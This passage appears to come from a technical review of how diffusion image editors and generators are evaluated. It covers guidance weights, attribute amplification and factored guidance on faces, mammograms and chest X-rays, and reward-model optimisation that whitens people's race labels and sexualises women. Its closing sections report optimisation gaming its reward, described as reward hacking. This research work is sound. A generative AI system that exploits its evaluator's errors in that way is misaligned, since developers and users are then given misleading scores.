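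A third explanation lies in the data. Effusion shares causes with several other lung findings and can look like them, since all of them can whiten the lower part of the image. Hospitals also X-ray their sickest patients most often, and those patients tend to have several problems at once. Many pairs of facial attributes, such as glasses and a smile, are not linked in these ways.

Correlations can also prevent an edit instead of adding a side effect. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes requests to add facial hair to women. A baseline editor added it with visible artefacts, but the paper's own editor suppressed the change because it contradicted correlations in the training photographs. Correlations may therefore have caused some of the failed edits that De Coninck and colleagues saw, and those failures would have weakened the link they were looking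 for.

Finally, guidance can exaggerate attributes that an edit should leave alone, as *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* shows for faces. This could add drift unrelated to any correlation with the target. The two studies therefore do not directly contradict each other. Zhou's result is good evidence that the evaluator's scores change together during editing, but weaker evidence that correlations between diseases cause the editor's side effects. Calculating the correlations from radiologists' labels and measuring the drift with a second classifier would show whether the pattern holds beyond one evaluator.

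### Rescoring the same images

Zhou's scores from the guiding model are enough, without a second classifier, to show that unconstrained guidance changed other findings far more than a steady rise in effusion required. Constrained guidance produced nearly as steady a rise with less than half the median drift. Its trend correlation was only 0.02 lower, so the target score alone would have given almost no reason to prefer either editor. The trainees' rankings add some support for constrained guidance over InstructPix2Pix.

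It is still unclear whether the constraint protected the rest of the chest or only the evaluator's scores for it. To test this, researchers could rescore the existing 96,000 edited images with a classifier trained on X-rays from other hospitals, then compare the editors at equal amounts of added fluid. If drift also fell by half on the new scores, there would be little reason to worry about a built-in advantage.

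Xing, Rasal and colleagues come closer to this design in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026). Their editor, RadCF, receives the requested attributes as inputs instead of following a classifier's gradient. They then use separate classifiers to check whether the target changed and the other attributes stayed the same. They also run null and reverse edits, as Monteiro and colleagues recommend.

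One of their tests changes the view (the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the chest) and should not change the patient's effusion status. RadCF produced the requested view in 99.6% of cases, the best of four methods. But the effusion classifier's reading matched the original status in only 72.6% of cases, and the other three methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2%. These similar scores could mean that four quite different editors all disturb effusion to a similar degree, or that the classifier often misreads effusion. The classifier's accuracy on the unedited X-rays is the baseline needed to distinguish these explanations. A second evaluator for CIB-Med-1 would need such a baseline for each of the 14 findings.

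## Checking what stronger guidance changes

Most diffusion models have a guidance weight that controls how closely a picture follows its label or prompt. A higher weight usually makes the requested attribute clearer, but it can also exaggerate attributes that should stay fixed, even when they are almost uncorrelated with the target. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reports an example from mammograms, where circular skin markers and breast density had a correlation of −0.04. Editing the markers at a high weight raised the AUC for density from 92.6 to 99.9 out of 100, so a classifier could separate dense from non-dense breasts almost perfectly.

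### What the guidance weight multiplies

Write $\epsilon(x_t, c)$ for the noise that the model predicts in a noisy picture $x_t$ given a condition $c$, such as a label or prompt, and $\epsilon(x_t)$ for its prediction without one. Classifier guidance, which *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) introduced, changes the prediction to

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

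where $p(c \mid x_t)$ is the classifier's probability for the label, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $w$ is the guidance weight. The sampler removes the predicted noise, so subtracting the gradient moves the picture towards the label. At $w = 0$ the classifier has no effect, and doubling $w$ doubles its push.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They hid the label from the model in a random share of training examples, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with and without it. During sampling, they combined the two predictions:

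$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t) = \epsilon(x_t) + \omega\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)], \qquad \omega = 1 + w$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction caused by the condition, and $\omega$ multiplies it. With perfect predictions, the bracket would be proportional to the gradient of $\log[p(x_t \mid c)/p(x_t)]$, so the generator would in effect act as its own classifier. Papers report the guidance weight as either $w$ or $\omega$, and $w = 3$ is equivalent to $\omega = 4$. All classifier-free guidance weights below are values of $\omega$, where 1 means no extra guidance.

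Ho and Salimans wanted to know whether classifier guidance did well on classifier-based metrics only because it exploited classifiers' errors. One such metric, the Inception Score, is high when a standard classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across pictures. On 128 by 128 pixel pictures, classifier-free guidance raised the score from 82 at $\omega = 1$ to 421 at $\omega = 5$, without using any classifier's gradient. But the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better, improved from 7.3 to 2.4 at $\omega = 1.3$ and then worsened to 21.5 at $\omega = 5$. The pictures also became less varied, and strongly guided ones had saturated colours. Someone who chose the weight by Inception Score would therefore go to 5 or beyond, well past the 1.3 that gave the best FID.

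### When people and CLIP disagreed

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which replaces the classifier's log-probability with CLIP's similarity between the picture and the caption. They trained a version of CLIP on noisy pictures for this. At a given FID, CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance.

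People disagreed with that ranking. Nichol and colleagues used human ratings to pick the best guidance weight for each method, then collected 1,000 pairwise judgements of realism and 1,000 of how well the picture matched the caption. They converted these judgements into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Guidance | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
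| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By the Elo formula, people would choose classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance 71% of the time for realism and 62% of the time for matching the caption. Nichol and colleagues suggest that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used to evaluate the images. A different CLIP model guided the images, but its training data included the evaluator's training data, so the two could easily share errors.

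The ratings show that CLIP score ranked the two methods in the wrong order, but they don't establish why. CLIP guidance did improve how well pictures matched their captions, though by less than CLIP score indicated. Its pictures would beat unguided ones 69% of the time for matching the caption, but only 52% of the time for realism.

*Guidance Matters* (2026) finds a similar problem in newer evaluators. ImageReward and HPSv2, both models of human preferences, give higher scores to images made with high guidance weights, even when oversaturation and artefacts have badly damaged the picture. The paper therefore compares each new guidance method with ordinary guidance at an equivalent weight. One method that had raised preference scores considerably showed no real improvement in quality.

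This bias complicates a result in *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026). For MeanFlow, a fast generator, FID was best near a guidance weight of 1, while the score from the preference model PickScore kept rising with the weight. The paper concludes that choosing by FID alone favours pictures that people would rate lower. That may be right, since GLIDE had its best FID at a weight of 1.5, but the comparison rated by people used 3. But if PickScore shares the bias of the other preference models, its rise is weak evidence that people would prefer still higher weights.

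### Attribute amplification

An editor usually receives the attributes that should stay fixed as conditions too. To add a smile to a picture of a young woman, it might use the condition "smiling, female, young". If the attributes are independent of one another given the noisy picture, the bracket in the formula splits into one term per attribute:

$$\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t) = \sum_k\,[\epsilon(x_t, c_k) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

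A single weight $\omega$ multiplies every term. At $\omega = 3$, the pull towards "female" and "young" triples along with the pull towards "smiling", so the woman may come out looking younger and more feminine, an effect called attribute amplification.

Reweighting, the approximate model of guidance from earlier, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a classifier gives the label "fluid" a probability of 0.65 for an X-ray with mild fluid and 0.95 for a version with obvious fluid. Guidance with that label then raises the probability of the obvious version relative to the mild one by a factor of 1.5 at $\omega = 1$ and 3.1 at $\omega = 3$. This happens even if the user only asked to change the patient's apparent sex.

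Amplification pushes each person further towards their existing label, so young faces get younger and old faces get older, even if age isn't correlated with the target. Drift instead moves everyone towards an attribute that is correlated with the target. For example, if smiling goes with make-up in the data, adding a smile tends to add make-up to everyone.

An auditor can separate shared drift from amplification by grouping the anchor images by their original label. Suppose that adding a smile changes the evaluator's "young" logit by an average of +0.9 among young people and −0.5 among old people. The shared drift is half the sum, +0.2, and the amplification is half the difference, 0.7. If the two groups were the same size, the overall average change would be +0.2, which reflects only the drift. The average absolute change would be 0.7, but it would also be 0.7 if every logit had shifted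 by that amount in the same direction.

Guidance can also strengthen drift in correlated attributes. A small version of GLIDE produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and Nichol and colleagues observed that classifier-free guidance amplified the model's biases. Neither prompt mentioned pink, so the colour must have come from associations the model had learned.

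### An earlier cause: training against hard labels

The term "attribute amplification" comes from *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024), which studied a variational autoencoder that edited chest X-rays without guidance. After ordinary training, the model often failed to make the requested change. When the requested change was to a patient's race, for example, a classifier detected the new race with an AUC of 68.9, compared with 93.8 for race in real X-rays.

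An existing remedy was to fine-tune the editor until a frozen classifier assigned high probabilities to the labels of the edited picture. This made the edits effective, but the labels included attributes that the edit should have left unchanged. Xia and colleagues describe a patient with mild fluid around the lungs, for whom the classifier gives a disease probability of 0.65. The recorded label is 1, so training the editor to change the patient's race also trains it to make the fluid more obvious.

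They replaced the hard labels of unedited attributes with soft labels, which are the classifier's probabilities for the original picture. In the example, the target becomes 0.65, so making the fluid more obvious now counts as an error. The requested attribute keeps its hard label.

| AUC | Real X-rays | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, after editing sex | 94.2 | 97.8 | 94.5 |
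| Race, after editing sex | 93.8 | 97.1 | 93.3 |
| Race, after editing disease | 93.8 | 97.3 | 93.8 |
| Sex, after editing sex | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

Like constrained guidance, soft labels hold a classifier's outputs steady, so an editor could satisfy them without preserving the attributes themselves. A second experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Xia and colleagues trained new classifiers only on edited X-rays and tested them on real ones. After training on sex edits, the race classifier had an AUC of 75.4 with hard labels and 92.4 with soft labels, close to the 93.8 from training on real images. The sex classifier fell further short, with 79.6 for hard labels and 90.0 for soft labels, compared with 99.6 for real images. The soft-label edits therefore kept most of the information about race, but their changes to sex were still not fully realistic.

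### Separate weights for separate attributes

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* addresses the amplification that comes from guidance. It splits the conditions into those that the edit should affect, including any legitimate consequences, and those that should stay fixed. Each group gets its own weight:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + \omega_{\text{aff}}\,[\epsilon(x_t, c_{\text{aff}}) - \epsilon(x_t)] + \omega_{\text{inv}}\,[\epsilon(x_t, c_{\text{inv}}) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

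To make this possible, the model represents each attribute in a separate block of numbers, and the sampler blanks out the blocks it does not need. With two groups, each denoising step takes three predictions instead of two. Trying different weights does not require retraining a model built with separate blocks.

The tests covered celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ), mammograms (EMBED) and chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR). For each dataset, a separately trained classifier measured the AUC of every attribute. The table gives changes in AUC relative to the same edit at $\omega = 1$. Ordinary guidance used a weight of 3, and factored guidance used 3 for the affected group and 1.2 for the fixed one.

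| Edit | Ordinary: target | Ordinary: off-target | Factored: target | Factored: off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (faces) | +12.3 | Sex +3.0, age +11.7 | +13.1 | Sex −1.5, age −1.0 |
| Age (faces) | +15.4 | Smile +11.0, sex +4.2 | +25.3 | Smile −0.8, sex −5.7 |
| Skin marker (mammograms) | +7.8 | Density +7.3 | +8.3 | Marker edit: density +1.4 |
| Density (mammograms) | +34.4 | Marker +5.3 | +35.2 | Marker −1.3 |
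| Fluid (X-rays) | +17.8 | Sex +5.3, race +15.5 | +18.8 | Sex +0.6, race +1.0 |

Factored guidance removed most of the exaggeration without weakening the target. It also made edits easier to undo. After a smile edit and its reverse, the average pixel error was 0.177 with factored guidance, compared with 0.263 with ordinary guidance and 0.113 at $\omega = 1$. For fluid in X-rays, the error was 0.154 with factored guidance and 0.244 with ordinary guidance.

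The 5.7-point fall for sex after age edits is a different side effect. In these photographs, the labels "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33. If making people older also makes them look more masculine, and making them younger does the reverse, the evaluator will separate men from women less well. Factored guidance does not prevent this correlated drift, which amplification may have hidden under ordinary guidance.

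### What a change in AUC means

The paper's headline result is for changing a patient's sex on a chest X-ray. It reports that the attributes that should stay fixed changed by an average of +0.6 with factored guidance and +10.7 with ordinary guidance. The detailed results show that these figures are for fluid alone. Race changed by −1.1 and +17.3, so the true averages are about −0.3 and +14.0, and the gap between the two methods is larger than reported.

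| Sex edit | Sex (target) | Race | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's AUC for the dataset | 99.1 | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| Ordinary, $\omega = 1$ | 92.4 | 75.6 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary, $\omega = 1.2$ | 95.2 | 79.3 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary, $\omega = 1.5$ | 97.7 | 82.4 | 95.7 |
| Ordinary, $\omega = 2$ | 99.3 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| Ordinary, $\omega = 3$ | 99.9 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| Factored, 1.7 and 1.2 | 99.2 | 76.9 | 91.5 |
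| Factored, 3 and 1.2 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 89.4 |

Amplification raises the AUC because it pushes the scores of pictures with and without an attribute further apart. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC would not detect an edit that made everyone look more diseased to the same degree.

The change in separation that one point of AUC represents also depends on the starting AUC. If the evaluator's scores follow bell curves of equal width, going from 88.8 to 99.5 widens the gap between the average scores of X-rays with and without fluid from 1.7 to 3.6 standard deviations. Going from 75.6 to 92.9 widens the gap for race from 1.0 to 2.1. Both gaps roughly doubled, although AUC rose by 10.7 points for fluid and 17.3 for race.

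The choice of baseline matters more. The edit at $\omega = 1$ had already made race and fluid harder to recognise than the evaluator's usual accuracy would suggest. Measured against that accuracy, ordinary guidance at $\omega = 3$ exaggerated fluid by 5.7 points and race by 6.5, while factored guidance left them 4.4 and 11.9 points too weak. The comparison is rough, because the edits used 1,500 X-rays chosen to balance race, and the evaluator's accuracy may come from a different selection. Still, little change from $\omega = 1$ doesn't show that an attribute matches the original.

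The baseline also distorts the comparison with soft labels. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reports an off-target change of +5.7 for the soft-label editor after sex edits, worse than its own +0.6. The 5.7 is exactly the disease AUC of 94.5 that Xia and colleagues published minus the diffusion model's 88.8 at $\omega = 1$. The same subtraction also reproduces the other figures for the hard-label and soft-label editors, for both sex and fluid edits. Against real X-rays, the soft-label editor's change was only +0.3. These results therefore do not show that factored guidance preserves disease better than soft labels do.

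### When factored guidance is likely to fail

The method requires a label for every attribute it protects, and someone must assign each attribute to a group. It can't protect an attribute such as a patient's pacemaker if the model has no input for pacemakers. Free-text prompts are even harder to handle because they aren't divided into attributes.

The formula also assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy picture. At the start of sampling, the picture is almost pure noise and carries little information about any attribute, so the assumption requires the attributes to be nearly independent in the data, and sex and age in the face photographs are not. The paper advises putting strongly linked attributes in the same group, but they then share a weight, so the user can no longer protect one while changing the other.

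If the assumption held exactly, giving every attribute a separate weight of 1 would produce the same picture as ordinary sampling at $\omega = 1$. In the paper's edits of smile and sex together, the AUC for sex was 85.5 with separate weights and 90.7 without, and the error after a reverse edit was 0.144 with separate weights and 0.117 without. Dependence between the attributes could explain these differences. The training could also explain them, because it hid either all of the attributes or none, so the model never trained on a partly blank condition.

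The weight for the fixed group also needs tuning. Attributes in this group tended to fade at a weight of 1, so most of the tests used 1.2. In X-ray edits of sex with an affected weight of 2.5, a fixed weight of 1.5 brought the AUC for fluid to 94.2, near the evaluator's usual 93.8, but race needed a weight of 2 to reach its usual level. Separate weights for race and fluid could bring both near their usual levels, but would require one more prediction per step.

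### Sweeping the guidance weight

A sweep repeats the same edits at several weights to find where side effects begin to outgrow the benefit. The following procedure works for ordinary guidance, and for factored guidance if the fixed group's weight stays constant during each sweep.

1. Before looking at any edits, set a minimum for the target and a limit for each off-target attribute. Base the limits on the original images, not on the edits at $\omega = 1$.
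2. Choose one set of anchor images for the sweep and another for the final check. Include both values of each off-target attribute, and reuse the same random seeds at every weight.
3. Start at $\omega = 1$ and increase the weight in small steps, such as 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Run a null edit at each weight as well.
4. Score every picture with an independent evaluator. For each off-target attribute, calculate the shared drift and the amplification separately.
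5. Plot each off-target change against the target change achieved, with one point per weight, which also allows a comparison of editors at equal target change.
6. Take the lowest weight that reaches the target minimum. If any off-target attribute has already passed its limit there, the editor fails, and a higher weight is unlikely to help.
7. Ask people to judge a random sample at the chosen weight and at the next one up, then repeat the measurements on the second set of anchors.

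In the sex edits above, suppose the target, sex, must reach an AUC of 99 and neither race nor fluid may exceed the evaluator's usual level by more than 2 points. Ordinary guidance first reaches the target at $\omega = 2$, where race is within its limit but fluid, at 98.0, is 4.2 points too high. At $\omega = 1.5$, fluid is acceptable, but sex reaches only 97.7. Raising $\omega$ from 2 to 3 adds 0.6 points for sex and 5.5 for race, so no tested weight meets these requirements.

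Factored guidance at 1.7 and 1.2 meets these requirements, with sex at 99.2 and fluid at 91.5. But race has fallen to 76.9. The limits should apply to decreases as well as increases, which would reject these guidance settings.

Choosing the guidance weight that changes the picture least is a poor shortcut, because measures of distance from the original often favour edits that barely alter it, as *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* points out.

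### The same problem in generated text

The Plug and Play Language Model (2020) uses an attribute classifier's gradients to adjust a language model's internal activations as it writes, for example to make a story more positive. Its developers measured success with human raters and separate classifiers. *Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two gave considerably different results for sentiment, and that the original paper did not discuss this gap in depth.

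Detoxification, which steers a model away from offensive text, had side effects on people the classifiers were supposed to protect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that it made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. The paper attributed this to spurious correlations in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) also found that detoxification reduced coverage of text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about text it still scored as highly toxic. This is classifier entanglement in text, where a dialect or the name of a group raises the toxicity score, so the model learns to avoid that dialect or name.

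Saaro and colleagues more recently studied how to correct the measurements. They asked each language model to write 10,000 short stories with a given sentiment, and had people label 100 per model. For Llama 3.3, people judged that 87% matched the request, while the figures from three classifiers were 61%, 72% and 80%.

If a classifier recognises a share $\text{tpr}$ of the successes and wrongly accepts a share $\text{fpr}$ of the failures, the success rate it reports is

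$$p_{\text{reported}} = \text{tpr}\cdot p + \text{fpr}\,(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the true rate. The human labels provide estimates of both shares, so one can solve for $p$. For Llama 3.3, this simple correction changes the three estimates to 88%, 87% and 92%. Saaro and colleagues use a Bayesian version that also accounts for the uncertainty from having only 100 labels.

The models in this experiment followed written prompts and had no classifier guiding them, so the disagreement arose without optimisation pressure. Guidance could make it worse by favouring outputs that a classifier wrongly accepts. The classifiers' error rates also varied between the models that wrote the stories, and Saaro and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for each model. A guidance sweep probably needs separate calibration at each guidance strength too, because a classifier that is accurate at $\omega = 1$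 may make quite different errors at $\omega = 3$.

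## Checking generators optimised against a reward model

Developers often improve a generator by raising its score from a reward model, but this can also change the pictures in ways nobody requested. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimised pictures of people at work, using prompts that named the job but not the person's race or gender. After optimisation with the reward model HPS, a classifier labelled as White 89.2% of the people it had first labelled Black, Asian or Latino.

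### How people's choices become a score

PickScore, HPS and ImageReward all learn from comparisons. Someone sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ that predict the choice:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the choices people made. If one output scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Only the difference between two scores affects training, so a single score means little by itself.

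| Reward model | Built from | Choices | Who chose | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 584,000 | Users of a web app | Written by the users |
| HPS (version 2) | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,000 | Paid annotators | DiffusionDB, reworded by ChatGPT, and photo captions |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | Paid annotators | DiffusionDB |

DiffusionDB is a public collection of prompts that people gave to an image generator. BLIP, like CLIP, is a model trained on pictures and text. The figures come from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

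These models predict choices between ordinary pictures fairly well. PickScore matched the users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts. But a choice does not show why the user preferred that picture. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured the more attractive picture, sometimes even when it followed the prompt less closely.

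A reward model that accurately records a mild preference can still change a generator's output a lot when optimisation is strong. Suppose that 60% of people choose the more saturated of two otherwise equal pictures. The reward model fits those choices best if saturation adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the score $s$. Reweighting the generator's output by $e^{\beta s}$, the model of optimisation pressure used earlier, then multiplies the odds of a saturated picture by $1.5^\beta$. If half of the pictures are saturated at first, the share rises to 60% at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 5$.

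### Optimising the noise or the generator

Magid and colleagues used a method from Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, which keeps the generator fixed and adjusts its starting noise. It works with generators that turn noise into a picture in one step, because the gradient then has to pass back through only that step. Each update replaces the noise $\varepsilon$ with

$$\varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon}\big[\lambda\,R(x, p) + K(\varepsilon)\big], \qquad x = G(\varepsilon, p)$$

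where $x$ is the picture that the generator $G$ makes from the noise and the prompt $p$, $R$ is the reward, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the weight on the reward. $K$ keeps the noise realistic:

$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \|\varepsilon\|^2/2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the noise. $K$ is largest when the noise has length $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is about 128 for a typical $d$ of 16,384.

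Eyring and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated generator should not show reward hacking while its noise stays close to the usual distribution. This is plausible for artefacts, but less so for changes between equally normal pictures. $K$ depends on the length of the noise, not its direction. Nearly all random noise has about the same length, so the direction determines what the picture shows. The noise for an Asian doctor can be the same length as the noise for a White doctor, so $K$ does not prevent the first from becoming the second.

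Eyring and colleagues also advise combining several rewards and taking no more than about 50 steps, because they do not want the noise that maximises the score. In one demonstration, when they rewarded a single colour in a picture of a car, the car changed colour first and then the background began to change.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights instead. Xu and colleagues pass ImageReward's gradient back through one late denoising step. In a 40-step process, they found that the estimated final pictures all scored low before step 15, and that the scores separated good pictures from bad ones only after step 30. They therefore choose a random step from 30 to 40, and keep the generator's original training loss to restrain the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning does not need the reward's gradient. The generator makes several pictures, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

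### Who appears in the pictures

To test whether optimisation changes the person in a picture, Magid and colleagues needed pictures of many kinds of people from neutral prompts, such as one for a doctor working in a hospital. The generators seldom produce that variety from neutral prompts, so the researchers first made reference pictures for 15 occupations, four races and two genders, using prompts that named the occupation, race and gender. They then searched for noise that gave a similar person under the neutral prompt. Starting from that noise, they optimised one reward at a time for 100 steps in three generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD.

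Race and gender here are the labels a classifier gives a synthetic person. Optimising against HPS changed 89.2% of non-White labels to White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP used directly as a reward. People first labelled White nearly always kept that label. The gender label changed from woman to man for more than 39% of women with ImageReward and more than 26% with CLIP.

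These numbers cannot be used to rank the three rewards by bias, because the rewards were not compared at equal gains. The weight $\lambda$ was 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP, and the scores have different scales. The runs also optimised harder than Eyring and colleagues recommend, each using a single reward and at least twice as many steps.

The pictures may also be fragile, because a search had to find the starting noise that produces them. Whatever the reward, almost any disturbance might return the generator to its usual output for the prompt, which is often a White person.

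Magid and colleagues included two relevant controls. One is an objective they call Incompression, which uses no trained model. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and measures the fine detail in each, using the same mathematics as JPEG compression. An objective with no training data should have no learned racial bias, so any racial shift it causes would come from the generator and the procedure. However, the paper's main text says the objective increases fine detail, while the supplement says it reduces it. The results appear only in charts, so there is no stated figure to subtract from the 89.2%.

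The other control sets $\lambda = -1$, so that each step lowers the reward. Non-White people mostly kept their labels, and under HPS and ImageReward more of the other people became Black. If any disturbance led back to a White default, lowering the reward would have done so too. The direction of the shift therefore depends on whether the reward is raised or lowered, which is the experiment's best evidence that fragile starting noise is not the whole explanation.

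### More sexualised pictures

A separate test used prompts that did specify gender, such as one for a full-body photo of a woman eating a pizza. A classifier sorted each picture into four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and Magid and colleagues flagged everything above the lowest level. Optimising against PickScore caused the largest increase in flagged pictures, 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they are average changes in a yes-or-no flag.

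The classifier may flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, which would exaggerate the gap, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Magid and colleagues also measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin. After optimisation against PickScore, this rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The optimised pictures include undressing and sexualised poses that were not in the prompts.

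The effect could come from PickScore's training data. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts with sexual phrases and banned some users, but acknowledge that sexual images remained. Nobody has retrained PickScore without those images to see whether the effect disappears.

### How much the CLIP classifier matters

The classifier that assigned race and gender also uses CLIP. It averages the CLIP embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender, to get one reference point for each of eight groups. It then gives each generated person the label of the nearest point. HPS and PickScore are also built on CLIP, and CLIP guided the search for starting noise. The classifier uses a smaller version, ViT-L/14, but two versions of CLIP can easily share errors.

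Optimisation could find patterns that move the CLIP embedding without visibly changing the person, like the specks on the nearly blank canvas. If that were the main cause of the relabelling, CLIP should have produced the most and ImageReward, which starts from BLIP, much less. The opposite happened, although the unequal weights weaken this evidence. The frozen generator also limits the available patterns, because every picture must be one it can generate.

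Ordinary misclassification matters more for small shifts than for large ones. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of White people but also labels 20% of everyone else White, correcting for those errors changes HPS's 89.2% to 92% and ImageReward's 76.1% to 75%, but cuts CLIP's 36.2% to 22%.

Lighting is harder to rule out. A reward that gives bright pictures higher scores could lighten someone's skin enough to change the label without changing the face. Magid and colleagues considered classifying skin tone instead but found it very sensitive to lighting and shading, and CLIP embeddings may have the same problem. People could check this by labelling a random sample of pictures from before and after optimisation. Until then, the shifts under HPS and ImageReward are too large to dismiss, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

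### Scoring matched images

Magid and colleagues also tested the rewards without optimising anything. They used three collections of matched pictures, in which the people differ in race or gender while the rest of the picture stays much the same. The labels come with the collections, so the CLIP classifier plays no part. After putting the scores on a common scale, they fitted

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \text{error}$$

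for each reward, collection and prompt. If a reward ignored race and gender, the last three coefficients would be close to zero.

HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest". If White faces score higher whatever the prompt, gradient ascent will tend to produce them, as happened in the optimisation runs. PickScore and CLIP had smaller gaps. VQAScore, which is based on a model's answer to whether the picture shows the text, ranked White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones.

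Magid and colleagues interpret the stable ranking as a built-in preference. But matching is never perfect, and some of the matched pictures differ in earrings, facial hair or background. If the pictures of White people were better made, a measure of quality alone would also rank them first for every prompt.

The results for gender are harder to explain this way. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men hold, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women hold, according to US employment statistics. The faces were the same for every job, so a fixed difference in quality could not have reversed the gap from one job to another. Men also scored higher for many jobs that women dominate, but women did not score higher for jobs that men dominate. Gaps were smaller when the picture included a uniform or workplace, perhaps because these were better evidence of the job than the person's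 gender.

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* separately reports that CLIP-based rewards encode perceived demographics in their visual features. Together, these results make classifier entanglement a likely cause of the shift towards White people. The generators may add to the shift, but an average over all three does not show how much each contributes. The matched pictures are less informative about sexualisation because they do not vary clothing. Testing the effect of clothing would require scoring pictures of the same person wearing more and less of it.

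### Watching scores that nobody optimised

Most developers will not run a full demographic audit. They can more easily run a held-out reward test, in which they optimise one score and track others that play no part in the optimisation. Zhou and colleagues did this with FASTER, optimising ImageReward at several strengths and tracking HPS, CLIPScore and an aesthetic score as the number of feedback rounds increased. In each round, the editor scores a new candidate and updates its small network.

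With a suitable reward strength, extra rounds improved ImageReward while the other scores recovered or stayed high. The highest strength raised ImageReward little more than the moderate settings did, and all three held-out scores fell as the rounds continued. Someone tracking only ImageReward would have missed this decline, because a score that levels off looks as if the optimisation has finished.

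The sweep covers only three source pictures, with one run per setting. If the change in a held-out score varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1, the average over three pictures has a standard error of 0.58, compared with 0.06 for 300 pictures. The curves show that the pattern can occur, but three pictures are too few to tell at what strength it usually begins.

Zhou and colleagues' main comparison uses 300 pictures, but it compares editing methods, not reward strengths. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain gradient ascent had the highest ImageReward of seven methods, at 1.95. Chang and colleagues' editor reached 1.90 but scored higher on HPS (0.267 against 0.262) and on the aesthetic score (5.81 against 5.54). Choosing by ImageReward, the optimised score, would have selected gradient ascent despite its lower results on the other two measures.

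*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* applies the test to fine-tuning. It trains Janus-Pro, a model that handles both text and images, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS, GDino, ORM, and HPS combined with GDino. GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, and ORM is a language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

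| Reward in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | GDino, ORM | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| GDino | GDino | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| HPS and GDino | Both, moderately | No clear pattern reported | Still oversaturated |

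DeQA measures image quality. The HPS curves stop at 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. PickScore and two other held-out scores did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. These results are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, and the 7-billion-parameter version behaved similarly.

The study calls this reward hacking, but falling held-out scores do not quite establish it, since they are also proxies. Its results on the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o judges the pictures, are more mixed.

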